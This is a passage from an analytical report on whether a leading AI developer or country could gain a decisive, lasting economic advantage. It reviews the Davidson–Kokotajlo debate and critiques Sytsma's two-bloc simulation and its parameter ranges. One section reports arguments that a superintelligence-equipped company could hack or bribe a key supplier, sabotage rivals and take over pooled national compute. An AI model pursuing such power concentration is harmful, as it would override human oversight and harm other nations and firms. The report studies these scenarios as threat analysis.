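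Britain had four centuries, but an AI leader might have only months before others have comparable software. A country that produces a quarter of world output has to triple its output relative to the rest of the world to reach half. If its economy doubled every three months while the others stood still, this would take just under five months (an original calculation). In the example with a hard ceiling, the gap stays above 100-fold for about that long. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year immediately after human-level AI arrives. At that pace, tripling would take 19 months, and a follower six months behind would reach the ceiling long before then.

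A single company would find this much harder. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before its rivals develop AI as good as its own. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month. He first bet against this because he estimated one doubling a year. He later concluded that the relevant pace is the one after software has levelled off, when the company would have better AI and more experience with robots. In the comments on Forethought's essay, he described a more plausible case with a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and doublings that start at about one a month and get faster. To overtake the rest of the world in six months, the company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average (an original calculation). Davidson still considers success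 unlikely.

### Trade, taxes and access to technology

No country makes everything its economy needs. The semiconductor industry alone depends on specialized firms in many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to recreate their work. Davidson thinks a leader might stop trading anyway. In his example, a sudden break cuts output to a third everywhere, so the leader's share stays above half, and a gradual separation would reduce output less. If the leader's economy later doubled every few weeks, it would soon make up the loss.

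Specialized firms could also demand a large part of the profits. Davidson's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips. It could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and wait six months to do business with a trailing competitor. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it or bribe its staff and suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because firms like this keep secrets on computers without internet access and in their employees' heads. He expected replacing ASML to take many months, even with its suppliers' help.

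Taxation could also spread the gains. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might earn the most by directing workers in other countries. If it directed workers in German factories, for example, the output would be part of the German economy and the German government could tax it. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the factory owners might keep most of the profit. Kokotajlo accepted that other countries would collect substantial sums, but doubted that the money would help them much, because he expected the leader to keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second-best.

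Whether money can buy advanced technology depends on who else has it. Davidson argues that once software progress levels off, Germany will have access to AI about as good as the leader's, and can catch up if industrial growth still has years to run. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial growth to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival has made up a six-month lag, the leader may already control more than half of the world economy in the ways that matter for further growth.

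Kokotajlo also expects a leader to use its lead to slow its rivals. A leading company might persuade its government to pool the country's compute in one project, nominally to beat China, and then run its own AI on most of that compute. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that sabotage could keep others from superintelligence for years. Software gaps close because the follower keeps working, which such sabotage would prevent.

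Hardware can keep improving after software has levelled off. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chips could raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude, and that making more of them, using only solar energy collected on Earth, could add another five. A leader that used its months of superior software to build chip factories would start this stage ahead. The follower would by then have equally good software but fewer factories, which would handicap it in the same way as having less compute.

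Davidson suggests that a leader could make its economic advantage permanent by claiming unclaimed resources, such as the sun's energy, of which only about a billionth reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the remaining energy, it would keep that share even after others caught up in technology. But if every country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, these claims would preserve existing shares without creating a dominant power.

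The coalition needed to pass the halfway mark might also be unstable. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a coalition might foresee this and refuse to start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country would be even more stable because its government can stop parts of the economy from breaking away.

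Even a much larger economy may not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. One reply was that a country so far ahead would probably develop technology that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces. In that case, the leader would need to develop and deploy it before its rivals' software caught up.

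## Simulations that vary all the parameters together

Most calculations so far change one or two quantities at a time. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma instead draws twelve inputs at random and runs a model of two economic blocs thousands of times. In about half of the runs, the leader ends up with at least 100 times the follower's income. That share depends mainly on net feedback, which is how strongly the gap reinforces itself minus leakage, and on the range Sytsma chose for it. The worked examples and recalculations below are this report's own unless the text names a source.

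### Technology, deployment and hardware

Each bloc's income depends on its capital, technology and labour. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in any job, so deploying more AI has the same effect as adding workers. The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- The technology gap is the difference in how much a unit of labour, human or artificial, can produce.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each bloc uses across its economy.
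- The hardware gap is the difference in the computing infrastructure available to run that AI.

All three are natural logarithms of a ratio, so 0 means parity. They change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

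The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Net feedback is λx. The equivalent terms for deployment and hardware, λz and λh, are always negative, so those gaps shrink unless something else sustains them. The other three coefficients link the gaps to one another. A bloc learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The hardware penalty applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, because a bloc cannot run AI if it lacks the chips or power for it.

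If the leader's technology starts twice as good and only net feedback matters, then at λx = 0.2 the gap grows to 2.3-fold after one year, 6.6-fold after five and about 170-fold after ten. At λx = −0.2, it shrinks to 1.1-fold after ten years.

Sytsma runs the model with two kinds of capital market. When capital adjusts quickly, investment immediately follows productivity. A leader with twice the technology and three times the effective labour per person then has six times the follower's income. When capital adjusts slowly, the leader at first has only about 3.5 times the follower's income, and the rest of the gap opens as the leader builds more factories and equipment.

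### Three routes to divergence

A run converges if a small lead fades after the head start ends. It diverges if the lead reinforces itself, which can happen in three ways.

1. **Self-reinforcing technology.** If λx is positive, better AI improves AI faster than the follower can catch up.
2. **Learning from deployment.** If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when β × ρ is larger than λx × λz, even if λx is negative. Technology and deployment then reinforce each other faster than each gap closes by itself.
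3. **Reinvested earnings.** If hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts fast, the gaps widen when β × μ is larger than λx × (λh + μ). The leader's extra income buys hardware, which lets it deploy more AI and learn more.

One of Sytsma's illustrative cases shows how much hardware matters. It sets λx, λz and λh to −0.2, so every gap would shrink on its own, but sets β and ρ high, at 0.9. With unlimited hardware, the technology and deployment gaps would together grow by about 70 percent a year, compounded continuously. When hardware limits deployment and μ is 0.1, the growth rate falls to about 15 percent. The limit slows the leader but doesn't stop it, because the leader's earnings let it overcome the limit faster than the follower can.

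In another case, which Sytsma calls a "stable gap", the lead persists for 20 years but stays bounded. That result also depends on limited hardware, because with the same coefficients and unlimited hardware the lead would grow by about 13 percent a year.

### Ranges and results

Sytsma draws every input evenly across its range and independently of the others. These are the six that matter most for whether the gaps widen:

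| Input (per year) | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Net feedback, λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; speed-up from automated AI research |
| Decay of the deployment gap, λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Decay of the hardware gap, λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from deployment, β | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
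| Effect of technology on deployment, ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment in hardware, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |

The 4,000 runs each cover 20 years, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and capital market. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges but stays below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
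|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 percent | 33.8 percent | 45.8 percent |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 percent | 37.6 percent | 38.8 percent |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 percent | 16.4 percent | 62.0 percent |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 percent | 21.4 percent | 58.4 percent |

About 21 percent of all runs converge, and 51 percent reach a 100-fold income gap. In Sytsma's example of how extreme that gap would be, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year. In the remaining 28 percent, the model is formally divergent, but the leader's income after 20 years is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Counting those runs as dominance would be misleading, since they end with a smaller gap than many rival economies have today.

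A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes the share of runs that converge, because the coefficients determine whether a lead grows and the head start only sets its initial size. If the logarithm of the income gap grows by 10 percent a year, the leader needs an initial advantage of about 1.9-fold to reach 100-fold in 20 years. At 25 percent a year, an initial advantage of 3 percent is enough.

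Of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, 1,942 (96 percent) have positive net feedback. Reinvested earnings account for 80 of the others and learning from deployment for two. Runs that begin with learning from deployment usually hit hardware limits, after which reinvestment takes over. Sytsma assigns every run with positive λx to self-reinforcing technology, even if the other loops contributed more to the gap, so the 96 percent may overstate that route's importance.

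In Sytsma's summary of the results, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with positive net feedback and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs take about three years.

### Robustness checks

Sytsma found that changing several assumptions made little difference. Lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold adds about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. Cutting capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of divergent runs by less than a point, and widening the range for depreciation has no material effect.

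Capital's share has little effect because, with fast capital, it cancels out of the equation for the income gap. With slow capital and plentiful hardware, it affects only how quickly the income gap follows the other gaps. Depreciation also mainly affects timing. The threshold matters little because gaps in this model grow faster than exponentially once they are large. If the logarithm of the gap grows by 50 percent a year, the gap goes from 50-fold to 100-fold in only four months.

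Sytsma also derives a version in which AI is an imperfect substitute for people, but does not rerun the simulations with it. As long as human labour still matters, extra AI adds less to output in this version, which weakens the loops that run through deployment. Once AI does most of the work, the equations behave much as before.

None of these checks changes the range for net feedback, which has a much larger effect.

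### How the range for net feedback shapes the result

Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so λx is positive in 62.5 percent of the draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 percent of those runs reach a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the rest. The overall share of 51 percent is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of runs in each group.

The share of runs that converge also follows almost entirely from the parameter ranges. No run with positive λx can converge, so the share cannot exceed 37.5 percent, whatever the other inputs are. If hardware limits deployment and capital adjusts fast, about 53 percent of the draws with negative λx meet the conditions for convergence. Multiplying 37.5 percent by 53 percent gives about 20 percent, which is close to the simulated share. If hardware never limited deployment, only about 5 percent of runs would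 converge.

That figure is low because of the ranges used for β and ρ. On average, β × ρ is 0.25, while λx × λz averages about 0.03 in runs with negative λx. Learning from deployment would therefore usually outweigh leakage if hardware did not limit it. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for the values of β and ρ. If the top of the range for β were 0.1 instead of 1, the convergent share would rise from 20 to about 35 percent.

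The next table changes only the range for net feedback. The shares that reach 100-fold come from reweighting Sytsma's results, and the convergent shares come from the condition for fast capital and limited hardware.

| Range for net feedback (per year) | Positive draws | Reach 100-fold | Converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 to 0.875 | 74 percent | at least 59 percent | 14 percent |
| −0.30 to 0.50 (Sytsma's range) | 62.5 percent | 51 percent | 20 percent |
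| −0.50 to 0.50 | 50 percent | 40 to 42 percent | 33 percent |
| −1.3 to 0.50 | 28 percent | 22 to 26 percent | 60 percent |
| −0.30 to 0 | none | 5 to 6 percent | 53 percent |

The reweighted shares are ranges because the published results don't show how often runs with λx below −0.30 would reach 100-fold. The upper figure is the share if they reach it as often as Sytsma's other runs with negative λx, and the lower figure is the share if they never do.

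The lower limit of −1.3 is roughly Gan's leakage rate of 10.6 percent a month, expressed per year. At that rate, a gap with no self-reinforcement would halve in six and a half months, compared with 2.3 years at Sytsma's lower limit of −0.30. AI developers have often copied one another in much less than 2.3 years. But a steady lag of about seven months is consistent with anything from almost no leakage to about 9 percent a month, depending on how much compute the follower has. Evidence about lags therefore cannot establish that −1.3 is a better limit than −0.30.

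The two models also measure different gaps. Gan's index tracks the capability of each country's best AI, while Sytsma's technology gap covers productivity across an economy. A country may copy a training method within months but still need years to use the resulting AI in its hospitals and factories, so slower leakage may be more appropriate for Sytsma's gap.

Gan's figure also covers only leakage, whereas λx is net feedback. In Gan's model, the capability gap can widen despite heavy leakage. When both countries race at full speed, the gap grows from 0.06 to about 0.65 on the capability index by the time the leader reaches the end of the index, because the leader's research accelerates and the follower's own research is too weak to keep up. The follower's time lag still shrinks slightly, from six months to about five.

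### The source of the upper limit

Sytsma's lower limit comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value, where 15 percent a year is the standard assumption. There was no comparable precedent for the upper limit, so Sytsma derived it from the software speed-up in Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought:

λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software, which corresponds to doubling every six months. Automated research multiplies this rate by m, which Sytsma sets at 4 from a range of 3 to 6. Only a share s of software progress matters for technology in general, and only a share θ of the speed-up remains as a gap after others copy what they can. With s at one-half and θ at one-quarter, the formula gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

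The upper limit changes in proportion to each of these numbers. At m = 6, it would be 0.875, as in the top row of the table. Sytsma bases s on an estimate that algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of AI progress, but θ has no such source. If a tenth of the speed-up remained as a gap instead of a quarter, the upper limit would be about 0.2.

A more basic problem is that the formula calculates a difference in growth rates and then uses it as a coefficient on the gap. If the leader's technology grows faster than the follower's by 0.5 a year, the logarithmic gap widens by 0.5 each year, however large it already is. The difference in growth rates is therefore a constant term, like the head-start term φ. Sytsma puts it in place of λx, where it is multiplied by the gap, so the yearly addition keeps growing.

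The two treatments agree only when the logarithmic gap is 1, or about 2.7-fold. Starting from there, adding a constant 0.5 a year produces a 400-fold gap after ten years, while using 0.5 as a coefficient produces a gap with 65 digits. When the gap is below 2.7-fold, the coefficient makes it grow too slowly.

Even a constant difference in growth rates of 0.5 a year would give the leader a more than 100-fold advantage if it lasted ten years. But Sytsma's derivation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the follower does the same six months later and gets the same speed-up, the difference in growth rates disappears after adding only about 0.26 to the logarithmic gap, which is a 1.3-fold advantage. With a two-year lead, the advantage would be about 2.9-fold.

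A true coefficient would measure how much faster the leader's research goes because its software is better. In the basic growth model, that is the feedback strength, p − d, times the leader's growth rate, minus leakage. If automation quadruples the growth rate to 5.6 a year, the coefficient before leakage depends on the returns to software research:

| Returns to software research | Coefficient before leakage (per year) |
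|---|---|
| r = 1.2 (p = 0.6, d = 0.5) | 0.56 |
| r = 1 (p = 0.6, d = 0.6) | 0 |
| r = 0.8 (p = 0.6, d = 0.75) | −0.84 |

Sytsma's upper limit of 0.5 is plausible, since r = 1.2 with little leakage would produce a value close to it. But the sign of the coefficient depends on r, which Sytsma's formula doesn't include.

The speed-up also cannot last for the whole simulation. Growth of 5.6 a year improves software by about 2.4 orders of magnitude annually. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the software ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, so the leader would reach it in 2.5 to 6.6 years. The median run with positive net feedback takes 10 years to reach a 100-fold income gap, and λx stays constant throughout. A constant λx would be realistic only if technology kept reinforcing itself through something other than software on existing chips, such as better hardware or robots.

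### Catch-up that strengthens with the gap

Sytsma acknowledges a related limitation in a footnote. The model's follower closes the same share of the technology gap each year, however far ahead the leader is. If catch-up became stronger as the gap grew, fewer runs would diverge, and the gap in the rest would settle at what Sytsma calls "a very large, but finite" level.

The size of the final gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap grows. Suppose λx starts at 0.25, the average of the positive draws, and falls by a fixed amount c for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the gap. If only technology matters, the gap stops growing when its logarithm reaches 0.25/c. The final gap is then about 150-fold at c = 0.05, 12-fold at c = 0.1 and 3.5-fold at c = 0.2. Modest extra catch-up could therefore eliminate most of the 100-fold outcomes, although links with deployment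 and hardware would raise the final gap.

Catch-up may be stronger when a follower is far behind, because it has more to copy and can choose the most useful discoveries first. But catch-up could also weaken with distance, because, as Kokotajlo argues about reverse engineering, a follower with much weaker AI may not be able to understand the leader's products. In that case, even some runs that start with negative net feedback could diverge once the leader was far enough ahead.

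### Interventions by the follower

Sytsma also tests whether the follower can prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader has five times its income. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows the leader's research, learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures. Sytsma applies each policy at three strengths, and the changes in the strong version are three times as large as those in the weak one.

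| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap averted, positive net feedback | 100-fold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 percent | 30.1 percent |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 percent | 67.5 percent |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 percent | 92.8 percent |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 percent | 19.3 percent |

When strong denial fails to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with positive net feedback and 6.9 years in the others. Sytsma concludes that the follower needs to know whether the leader is pulling ahead through reinvested earnings or self-reinforcing technology, because a policy that works against the first may do almost nothing against the second.

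The contrast partly reflects the size of the interventions. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06 a year. Positive draws extend up to 0.50, so that change makes only 12 percent of them negative, which is close to the 11.5 percent of runs in which strong denial works. The same reasoning gives 8 percent for medium denial and 4 percent for weak denial, slightly above the simulated results. The simulations therefore show that small reductions in λx seldom stop a strongly self-reinforcing lead, but they don't include larger reductions.

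A larger reduction may be possible. If the follower copied one more percentage point of the gap each month, λx would fall by 0.12 a year, twice the effect of strong denial. Neither of Sytsma's policies focuses on helping the follower copy more. The 92.8 percent figure is also based on only about 80 runs, all drawn from ranges in which reinvestment rarely produces an extreme gap.

Sytsma also reports that weak interventions made early work better than strong ones made late. This fits the runs with positive net feedback, where strong denial prevents about 25 percent of 100-fold gaps if it starts early enough. It fits the other runs less clearly, because strong denial works almost equally well there over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

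### Other simulations with a leader and a follower

No other published simulation seems to combine two competing actors with random draws of every main input. The available alternatives help check particular assumptions.

Gan refits one set of equations to different scenarios. When the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leakage rate needed to match the same lag and catch-up time rises only from 10.6 to 11.2 percent a month. The leakage estimate therefore changes little with takeoff speed, but it still depends on the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take a year.

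Forethought's essay on national economies uses accelerating growth curves in which one economy starts 50 percent larger than its rival. Once the larger economy has grown tenfold, it is six times the rival's size, and once it has grown a hundredfold, it is about 50 times the rival's size. The curves leave out trade and copying. Sytsma's model includes leakage but relies on uncertain ranges to weigh leakage against self-reinforcement.

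In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev varies the strength of feedback in a simulation with a single actor. Raising the gain from AI to research from 0.5 to 15, with everything else fixed, cuts the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from 53 years to less than six months. A six-month lead would cover about 1 percent of the longer interval and all of the shorter one. Burtsev also simulates three networks of several actors, but they differ in research effort, delay and sharing all at once, so the results don't show which of these differences separates the leader from the rest.

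A technical note on catch-up growth by the funder Coefficient Giving examines deployment in more detail. In its model, a machine takes over a task once it can do the task more cheaply than a person, so countries with cheap labour would switch to machines later even if they could buy the same ones. A deployment gap could therefore persist after the technology gap had closed, and reinvested earnings could enlarge this kind of lead. The note also points out that land, energy or materials may limit how far such growth can go. The only such limit in Sytsma's equations is computing hardware, which the leader can always expand by spending more.

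*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), later work from RAND, models leakage from the perspective of the actors who copy. In its model, the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. This makes any fixed capability hard to monopolize for long, but a leader can still stay ahead if it develops new capabilities as it loses its monopoly on old ones.

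The economist Anton Korinek was among the reviewers of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, but nobody appears to have published an independent rerun or a detailed critique of the model. A useful rerun would draw r and leakage separately, calculate λx from them, and let λx fall as software approaches its ceiling. The share of runs with a 100-fold gap would then depend on quantities that researchers can try to measure, rather than on a single range that combines them.
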